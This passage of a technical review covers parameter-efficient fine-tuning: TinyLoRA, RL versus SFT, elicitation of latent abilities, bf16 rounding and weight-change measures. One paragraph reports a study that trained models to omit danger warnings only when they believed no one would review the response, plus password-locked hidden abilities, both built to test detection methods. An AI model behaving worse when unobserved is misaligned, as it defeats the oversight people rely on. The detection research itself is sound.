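$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Training changes only the u numbers in v, and several matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in all. If each group of 16 matrices shares one number, that gives 13 numbers after rounding up, which is probably where the figure comes from.

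Suppose there is one trained number, v, and W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that U and V are identity matrices and Σ equals W. Let P have rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1). With v = 0.1, the weight change has rows (0.3, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.1). All four entries of W change, and doubling v would double each change. Similarly, the 13 numbers can change all of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in Qwen's adapted matrices, though each number can change weights only in fixed proportions.

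### Two baselines for one model

In the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues compared SFT with RL that rewarded exactly correct answers, at many update sizes. RL reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while SFT reached 83% and 84% at the same sizes. With 13 parameters, SFT gained 7 points over the base model, nearly half of RL's 15-point gain, although Morris and colleagues write that SFT models with updates this small "barely outperform" the base model.

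They also trained the model by RL on 8,523 harder maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | Full fine-tuning (7.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
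| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Here the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, 12 points above the baseline in the other experiment. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from another team's paper, and they don't explain the difference. A plausible cause is a difference in the prompt, the required answer format, or the program that extracts the answer. The 3-billion-weight version shows a gap in the same direction. Its borrowed baseline is 76.0%, but Morris and colleagues describe a score of 70% after training as an improvement of more than 10 points, so their own baseline was below 60%.

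If the set-up is the cause, up to 12 of the 15 points that RL gained with 13 parameters may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The GSM8K row in the table supports this, since training 13 parameters added 3.6 points and full fine-tuning added 3.5. The row also shows the weakness of d90, the number of parameters needed to reach 90% of full performance. That target would be 82.5%, which the model already exceeds before fine-tuning, so d90 would be zero.

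The harder benchmarks are better evidence that the small update did something substantial. On average, training 13 parameters recovered 9.8 of the 14.9 points that full fine-tuning gained, or about two thirds, and training 196 recovered 87%. But whether 13 parameters suffice depends on the benchmark. Nearly two thirds of the 13-parameter gain comes from AIME and AMC, contests with only 30 and 40 problems. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, 13 parameters recovered 1.4 of 12.9 points, while 196 recovered 11.4.

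The number of parameters needed also depends on the model. A Llama 3 model barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Among 3-billion-weight models trained with 100 parameters, Llama reached 60% and Qwen 74%. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about ten times fewer parameters than Llama models for the same performance, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main RL experiments because, it said, Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves maths performance. The two families also differ in architecture and the rest of their training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Qwen's advantage comes from exposure to maths problems.

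### Does the reward carry too little information to need more?

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between RL and SFT by the amount of information in the training signal. In RL the model writes the answers itself, so the only news is the reward. If a fraction p of answers is correct, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the answers are correct, 0.8 bits at 76% and 0.29 bits at 95%. In SFT the model has to reproduce every token of a given solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right.

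Thinking Machines makes the same argument more formally. In policy-gradient RL, the gradient of the answer's log-probability depends only on the model and its answer, so an update's only information about the reward function is the single score that multiplies this gradient. If the model never earns a reward, the score is always the same, so the model learns nothing.

The limit of one bit per answer is an average, and a surprising reward can provide much more information. If 1,024 rules for solving a problem are equally likely to be right, and only one leads to the answer the model gave, a reward for that answer rules out all the others. It removes 10 bits of uncertainty, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain how a single training example can settle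 which rule a task requires.

The argument works well for LoRA. Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters, more than enough capacity for those bits, and it matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning. In SFT on larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity.

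However, the same count doesn't explain TinyLoRA. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 GSM8K problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the data. This produced 90,000 rewards, each carrying at most one bit. The update's thirteen 16-bit numbers can store 208 bits. The rewards could supply over 400 times that much information, so a lack of information in the rewards can't be why 208 bits were enough.

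It also doesn't explain how much worse SFT did. Thinking Machines estimates that the loss on typical language-model datasets is around 1 bit per token. If the solutions average 100 tokens, 7,500 of them contain about 750,000 bits, roughly eight times the limit for the rewards. But Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same performance.

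Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come close to directly testing whether tiny updates work only because the training signal carries few bits. They trained TinyLoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary RL and with on-policy distillation, in which the model still writes its own answers but a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token. If the explanation were right, tiny updates should have done worse with this richer feedback. On maths problems, the richer feedback instead produced average training rewards 10% higher than ordinary RL in the same number of steps.

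This counts against the idea that a tiny update needs a sparse signal. It is compatible with the other half of Morris and colleagues' explanation, that RL separates useful features from irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, features that help are rewarded more often than not, while the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out. RL also gives feedback on the model's own answers, so the model doesn't have to copy somebody else's style. To separate these explanations, one could run SFT with 13 parameters on correct solutions the model wrote itself. If SFT did about as well as RL, the source of the solutions would matter more than the training objective.

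Small supervised updates can sometimes work too. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1 model were enough to give the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance.

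### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Twenty-six bytes can't hold the facts and methods needed for competition maths, so the trained model must get most of them from its pretrained weights. Training may elicit an existing ability by making the model use it more reliably, or it may teach something new but compact, such as a habit of checking each step, that combines existing skills in a new way. Morris and colleagues lean towards elicitation, suggesting that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer solutions.

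The difference matters for safety because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to unlock a dangerous ability if the model already has it. They propose a measure called excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss on the correct answer. After training, one subtracts what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

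$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example, θ_{i−1} the weights just before training on example i, and L_test(θ*) the final model's average loss on new data.

Suppose a model's losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.5. The four losses total 5 bits, and they would total 2 bits if each equaled the final loss, so the excess is 3 bits. Another model that takes 1,000 examples to go from 3 bits to 0.5, with an average loss of 1.75, has an excess of 1,250 bits, although both models start and finish with the same loss. The first model's small excess suggests that it only learned from the examples which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" could all be acceptable replies, and one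 example is enough to show which kind the task calls for.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to language models and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. In its controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Since the measure needs a correct answer to compute a loss, it applies directly to SFT but not to RL.

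*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The paper suggests that this relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

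Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a version of this on models whose history they controlled. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the response. Control copies never learned to do this. They then fine-tuned both kinds on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour while letting only 5% of the parameters change. The copies with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the controls in all five cases tested. Neither kind learned from the examples when far fewer parameters could change, and both did when all of them could, so the method works only when an intermediate number can change, and it needs a control.

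Their results on public models show why a parameter count alone can't establish whether a model already has an ability. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation. In one comparison, training 5% of a LoRA adapter was enough to bring this out almost fully, whereas getting the model to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. Another analysis in the same paper puts the figure for distress at 15% to 25%, so the gap may be smaller. Gemma can presumably already write Greek, though, so the count seems to reflect how inclined a model is to do something as well as whether it can. A low count is evidence that training brought out an existing ability, but a high count doesn't show that it taught a new one.

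For TinyLoRA, the easiest check would be to give the untrained model better prompts, a longer answer budget and a less strict answer checker. Any gain these changes reproduce did not require new weights. A stronger experiment would test whether 13 parameters are still enough for a task that can't have been in the pretraining data, such as arithmetic in an invented notation. Another would compare models that have a hidden ability with models that lack it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password. If 13 parameters unlocked the ability in these models but couldn't produce it in matched models that had never learned it, that would support the view that TinyLoRA elicits existing abilities. If they worked equally well in both, 13 parameters could be enough for a new skill too.

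### The same problems can need very different numbers

Prasad and colleagues found that, for the same model and the same maths problems, the number of parameters needed varied more than 3,000-fold between styles of written solution. The number therefore can't depend only on how much maths the model already knew.

They argue that a good chain of reasoning makes the link between question and answer easier to compress. A model may have no direct route from a word problem to its answer but already be able to do each small step of a solution. Learning to produce the steps then requires little change to the model, even though it has to predict more tokens. Two further experiments support this. Adding two irrelevant steps to short solutions raised the number of parameters the 4-billion-weight model needed from 3.9 million to 533 million. Replacing half of the short solutions with ones that led to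 a wrong answer raised the number to 2.7 billion and reduced average test accuracy from 33% to 21%.

The ranking of styles also held when Prasad and colleagues changed the target accuracy. The correlation between a lower parameter count and higher accuracy was weaker in the smaller Gemma model, which has 1 billion weights, at 0.75 compared with 0.93. How well the model predicted the solutions, token by token, before fine-tuning was only somewhat less correlated with accuracy, at 0.63 and 0.82, and takes much less compute to measure. This fits the elicitation account, since solutions close to what the model would already write should need smaller changes.

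More reasoning was not always better. On a group of visual and pattern puzzles, such as counting rectangles and continuing number sequences, answering directly needed the fewest parameters (0.4 million) and gave the highest accuracy. Prasad and colleagues compared only four styles on these puzzles, so the perfect rank correlation they report is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a small update guarantees

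Whether an ability is new or old, an update that fits into a few bytes has little room to memorise its training examples. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for RL. For a right-or-wrong reward, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here m is the number of training problems, n the number of answers sampled for each, and C the compressed size of the weight change in bits. Like the generalisation bound in the previous section, the argument relies on there being few possible models of a given size. In RL a model's answers are random, so Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers for choosing tokens in advance. Each model is then a fixed function of the problem and those numbers.

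The maths dataset has 456,285 problems, with 64 answers per problem. With δ = 0.05, a weight change of 5,000 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters, stored at 2.3 bits each, would lower it by more than 200 points, so the guarantee would be meaningless.

They could not get a good enough model by training such a small adapter with RL alone, so they trained a rank-64 LoRA teacher with RL, distilled it into a TinyLoRA student, and rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final weight change, not on how it was found. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

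Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model "new capabilities" that generalise. The bound supports the claim that they generalise, but not that they are new. Their general-knowledge test accepts an answer only if it appears inside a particular formatting command, and the database test also requires special tags. A base model that knows the answer but formats it wrongly scores zero, so training could raise scores on unseen questions just by teaching the format.

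The formula also applies to Morris and colleagues' smallest update. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 64 answers per problem, the penalty is about 12 points. If the 13-parameter model also scored 91% on its training problems, its accuracy on new ones would be at least 79% with 95% confidence. This is above the 76% baseline but well below the 88.2% one, so the conclusion still depends on which baseline is right. The guarantee holds only for new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems, and it covers only the compressed model, not a fully fine-tuned model with the same score.

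### Enough is not the same as what happened

These results show that a solution exists within a small set of possible weight changes. Full fine-tuning searches a far larger set and may find a different solution, so it may change more than a handful of things in the model.

The toy problem from the previous section, in which three weights starting at zero must sum to 1, illustrates this. Training one number along the direction (1, 2, −1) led to the solution (0.5, 1, −0.5). If all three weights are trained, the slope of the squared error is the same for each, so gradient descent goes to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Both solutions have zero error, but the cosine similarity between the two weight changes is only 0.47. The change with one trainable number is also more than twice as long (1.22 compared with 0.58), so training fewer numbers doesn't necessarily move the weights less.

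In a large model, the two changes are likely to overlap even less. A random subspace of d dimensions contains, on average, a share d/D of the squared length of any fixed vector in D dimensions. With d = 13 and D = 6.5 billion, that share is 2 in a billion. If full fine-tuning moved the weights by a distance of 10, the part of that movement along 13 random directions would have a length of only about 0.0004. TinyLoRA's directions are not completely random, since they come from the pretrained matrices, so the overlap could be larger. But Morris and colleagues compared accuracies, not weight changes, so their results don't show that full fine-tuning moved the model in directions similar to TinyLoRA's.

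Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning in RL and that both kinds of model developed longer reasoning with self-checking. But similar learning curves and behaviour don't imply similar weight changes, and Shuttleworth and colleagues had already found differently structured changes in models with equal accuracy. Measuring how large, sparse or high-rank the change from full fine-tuning is requires subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it.

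## Distance, sparsity and rank of the weight change

Full fine-tuning produces a matrix of changes, ΔW, for every weight matrix W in the network. Researchers commonly measure the size of these changes in five ways, and the same update can be large by one measure and small by another. The best-known finding from these measures, that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, depends heavily on how the computer rounds those weights.

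### Five measures of one update

Euclidean distance is the length of the change:

$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

where the σ_k are the singular values of ΔW. Relative distance divides this by the length of W. The largest singular value is the most that ΔW can alter the layer's output for an input of length 1. Rank counts the singular values that aren't zero. The share of weights changed counts the entries that aren't zero, so it equals 1 minus the update sparsity.

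| Change to a 4 × 4 matrix | Distance | Largest singular value | Rank | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.25 in every entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 in each diagonal entry | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 25% |
| ±0.25 in every entry, with signs that make the rows perpendicular | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 100% |

All four changes have the same length, but a change to every entry can have rank 1, while a change to a quarter of the entries can have full rank. The differences between these measures grow with the size of the matrix. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all directions has a largest singular value of 1/64.

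Rank also counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. A weight change with singular values 1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 has rank 4, although one direction accounts for more than 99.999% of its squared length.

The distance between two models is easier to interpret as a fraction of the weight vector's length. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 26 between the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and its base model. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) list an average weight magnitude of 0.0124 for Qwen2.5-7B. With 7.6 billion weights, the full weight vector has a length of at least 1,080, so instruction tuning moved the model by at most 2.4% of that length.

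### Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL. Their definition of RL includes methods such as DPO and KTO, which learn from fixed preference data, as well as methods that train on the model's own fresh answers. They report that RL left about 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

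Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. In the four models checked, the weight changes had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Even a very sparse update can have full rank. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a 4096 × 4096 matrix does, though it changes just 0.02% of the entries. Changes scattered over 5% of a matrix will almost always have close to full rank.

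They then repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and over 90% of their weights matched the originals to within 0.00001. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights had barely moved in the first run.

The headline range depends on a tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix also gives results for a tolerance a thousand times smaller, which counts nearly every difference:

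| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The same appendix lists a Mistral model trained with ORPO, another preference method, that changed 47% of its weights even at the looser tolerance.

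*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scaling the tolerance to the size of each weight, so that only identical stored values count as unchanged. (These are not the Zhu and colleagues who proved guarantees for TinyLoRA.) In 12 RL models, mostly newer ones, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models. The gap between RL and SFT is still large with this better measure, but in several of these models RL changed around half the weights or more.

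### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with their magnitude. For values between 1/64 and 1/32, such as 0.02, the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012.

During training, the program usually keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of each weight and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. Suppose a weight starts at the bf16 value 0.020020 and training raises it by 0.000001 per step, a typical step for the Adam optimiser at a learning rate common in RL. After 60 steps the master copy holds 0.020080, but the bf16 copy is still 0.020020. Two steps later the master copy is past the midpoint between 0.020020 and the next bf16 value, 0.020142, so the bf16 copy jumps to 0.020142. Comparing bf16 checkpoints with the starting one would show no change at step 60 and about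 twice the true change at step 62.

Without a master copy, each small step would be lost and the weight would never change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that an update of 0.00001 can't change any bf16 weight larger than about 0.004. In SmolVLA, a robot-control model, 88% of the weights in the action-producing part are larger than that.

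Rounding can also raise the rank of the weight change. For example, adding 0.0001 to every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is a rank-1 change. Neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01 and 0.00024 apart near 0.05. If the diagonal weights are near 0.01 and the other two are near 0.05, the diagonal weights change and the other two round back to their original values. The stored change is then a diagonal matrix of rank 2, and only half its entries are nonzero.

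Measurements during training show the same effect. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of a 30-billion-weight model's bf16 values changed at each synchronisation, although nearly all the 32-bit master weights did. In a format with finer spacing, 2.4% changed. (These figures cover one or a few steps, so they are higher than the sparsity of a whole run.)

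When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. This weakens the comparison between RL and SFT, because SFT generally uses higher learning rates. They also cite *RL's Razor* as finding that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so it was stable only at rates where rounding hides most updates.

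Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that resemble the model's own outputs. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. The explanations are compatible, since familiar data may push the weights less consistently in one direction. But unless the learning rates match, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the data.

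Rounding can't be the whole explanation either, because the master copy adds up small steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.003, which is about 25 times the gap between representable values near 0.02. One of Zhu and colleagues' models trained for over 3,000 steps, and more than a third of its weights were still unchanged. The steps for those weights must have been small or have largely cancelled out.

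### Hidden changes can matter

A weight change that disappears in rounding may still affect behaviour if the model runs in higher precision. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested this with logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. One training step on a Qwen3 model raised accuracy on 64 puzzles from 17% to 84% when they ran the model in 32 bits. The bf16 version stayed at 19% for three steps.

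If each of 1.7 billion weights moved by about the learning rate, 0.000001, that step had a length of only 0.04. By comparison, random noise of length 87 left the scores of the larger Qwen2.5-7B unchanged in Chen and colleagues' tests. Such a large gain from one step probably means that the model could already solve the puzzles and that the step changed something simpler, such as how the model finished its answers. Even so, the step clearly changed the model's behaviour a lot while leaving its bf16 weights "unchanged".

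Across the other experiments, a saved 32-bit model could score 12 to 50 points below its rounded bf16 copy, because RL had rewarded answers from the rounded copy. Anyone who compares weights should therefore say which copy they used and test that copy's behaviour.

### Where RL updates land

The finding least affected by the rounding objection is about where the updates go. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated each matrix's principal singular directions (the ones it amplifies most) and left the singular values nearly the same, while SFT changed both much more. This held for two Qwen3-14B models that performed about equally well on maths, one trained with SFT and one with RL. The RL pattern also appeared in models trained to use tools and models trained on human preferences.

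These measurements describe whole matrices, so they don't depend on counting which entries survived rounding. But a shorter update also rotates the principal directions less, because the sine of the rotation angle is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_1(\Delta W)}{\sigma_k(W)-\sigma_{k+1}(W)},$$

where k is the number of principal directions. The two 14-billion-weight models were matched on maths scores, not on distance, so some of the difference may simply come from RL making a smaller change.

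Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt each weight matrix from its principal directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding alone could produce this pattern. With steps of 0.000001 in one direction, the stored value of a weight near 0.002 changes after about 8 steps, while a weight near 0.02 needs about 61. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between the remaining principal weights and the weights RL changed fell further, as expected if rounding were the cause.

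The same problem affects the agreement between runs. In pairs drawn from five RL runs on one model, about 58% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, in a typical matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. But runs from one model also start with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change. In another test, the team rotated or shuffled attention weights in two layers without changing the model's function, and the overlap in those layers dropped to chance. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers RL, but rotating or shuffling the weights also moves the small ones to new positions.

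This objection applies less to their experiment with PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its adapter in the principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. Together, the results support a consistent tendency for RL to leave the principal directions unchanged, but it is still unclear how strong this tendency is for updates of equal length.

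### Intruder dimensions in LoRA

Principal directions also distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues look for "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none in the original. They take the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in the fine-tuned matrix and compare each with every singular vector of the original. A vector is an intruder if its highest cosine similarity is below a chosen cut-off.

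A 4 × 4 example shows how an intruder dimension can appear. Let W be diagonal with entries 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that its singular vectors are the four coordinate axes. If we add a rank-1 matrix whose entries are all 0.25 (largest singular value 1), the strongest direction of the sum still has a similarity of 0.95 with W's strongest direction. If every added entry is 2.5 instead, the sum's strongest direction has a similarity of at most 0.58 with any of W's singular vectors, so it counts as an intruder under a cut-off of 0.6. This highest similarity can't go below 0.5 in four dimensions, but it can be as low as 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

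Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten directions. Llama 2 7B models trained with LoRA had them at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 version trained on maths had none. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did more training data, up to a point. LoRA usually multiplies the product of its two factors by α/r, where r is the rank. With α fixed at 8 instead of rising with the rank, intruders appeared at every rank, and the models forgot more even though they learned the new task equally well.

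To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on maths, reducing it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. That control isn't well matched, though, because shrinking an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning, while shrinking an original direction damages the pretrained model. Intruders can't account for all forgetting, since full fine-tuning produced none and still usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. But when the team trained a model on six tasks in sequence, LoRA added new intruders with each task and lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did.

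Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, provide a better control and a theory of when intruders appear. For a LoRA change γAB, where γ is the constant multiplier, they predict that an intruder appears once someone scales the trained change by

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(AB)}.$$

Here θ̄ is a threshold calculated from the original matrix's singular values, and σ₁(AB) is the largest singular value of the product. If θ̄ is 3 and γσ₁(AB) is 2, then s* is 1.5, so the trained layer has no intruder but would gain one if its change were 50% larger. Full fine-tuning stays below the threshold because it spreads its change over many directions.

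Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. This was no better than assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold, although that requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for telling which layers had intruders. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

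At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo 2's layers, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. Doubling the Mistral adapter's weight change raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 9,092. When Xie and Alanwar compared changes of equal length, layers above the threshold contributed up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. This supports Shuttleworth and colleagues' causal claim more directly than their own control did.

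However, *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders but a large part of its weight change in those directions, or the reverse. The count also depends on the similarity cut-off and on how many directions one checks.

### What each measure can be compared across

| Measure | Different models | Different learning rates, same starting model | Different number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
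| Euclidean distance | No, because it grows with the number and size of the weights | Yes | Only if most changes are well above the rounding gap |
| Relative distance | Roughly, but rescaling neurons alters it | Yes | Only if most changes are well above the rounding gap |
| Largest singular value | Only relative to the original matrix's singular values | Yes | Probably, if rounding errors are small beside it |
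| Rank | Only if small singular values count as zero below a stated cut-off | Only with the same cut-off | No, because rounding can raise it |
| Share of weights changed | Only with similar weight sizes and training settings | No, because a higher rate alone raises it | No |
| Number of intruder dimensions | Only with the same cut-offs, and thresholds differ between models | Yes | Probably, if rounding errors are small |

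To compare SFT and RL fairly, researchers would need to start both from the same model, save the 32-bit master weights, and run each method at several learning rates. They could then compare the two methods at equal distance from the starting weights and at equal task performance.

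## Whether weight geometry predicts behaviour

Comparing SFT and RL at equal distance would show how each method moves the weights, but not whether the move tells us anything about the model's behaviour. There are three standards by which to judge a geometric measure:

- Correlation: across a set of training runs, the measure and the behaviour rise and fall together.
- Prediction on new models: a rule fitted to some models gives the right answer, without adjustment, for models that played no part in fitting it.
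- Causal explanation: changing the measured property, while keeping other things as equal as possible, changes the behaviour as expected.

Across fine-tuning runs of one model, the distance the weights move may correlate with how much the model forgets. But the same distance might be harmless in a model with larger weights. And if a high learning rate causes both the distance and the forgetting, limiting the distance without lowering the learning rate might not help.

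### KL divergence in two directions

The strongest rival to the weight measures is a measure of outputs, the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes y, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence depends on which model is P. In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of two next words from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence was 0.37 nats with the fine-tuned model as P. With the base model as P, it is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats.

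If fine-tuning lowers the second word's probability further, to 0.001, the first version rises only to 0.69, but the second rises to 2.76. The second version, called forward KL, is large when the fine-tuned model gives very low probability to something the base model often produces, so it is a natural candidate for predicting forgetting.

### How well KL divergence predicted forgetting

*RL's Razor* compared SFT and RL on four tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and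 forgetting. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting.

Comparing possible predictors of forgetting takes far more runs than is practical with language models, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 images of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit label of the right parity as correct, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. This gave about 500 results per training method, counting checkpoints taken during training.

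For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measure | R² in the small network |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
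| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Update sparsity | No fit |
| Rank of the weight change | No fit |

In 32-bit training, every method produced dense, full-rank updates, so forgetting could not be fitted against sparsity or rank, and neither measure could explain why some runs forgot more than others.

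The weight measures did much worse than KL divergence but still had some predictive value, since an R² of 0.58 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.76. All these comparisons come from one tiny network. For the language models, the paper reports a fit only for KL divergence, with an R² of 0.71, so we don't know how much better than weight distance it would do there.

The Fisher-weighted distance should have predicted forgetting on the old task very well, because it approximates KL divergence for small weight changes and the Fisher matrix was computed from that task's inputs. Its mediocre fit suggests that the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold, or that the matrix was estimated too crudely.

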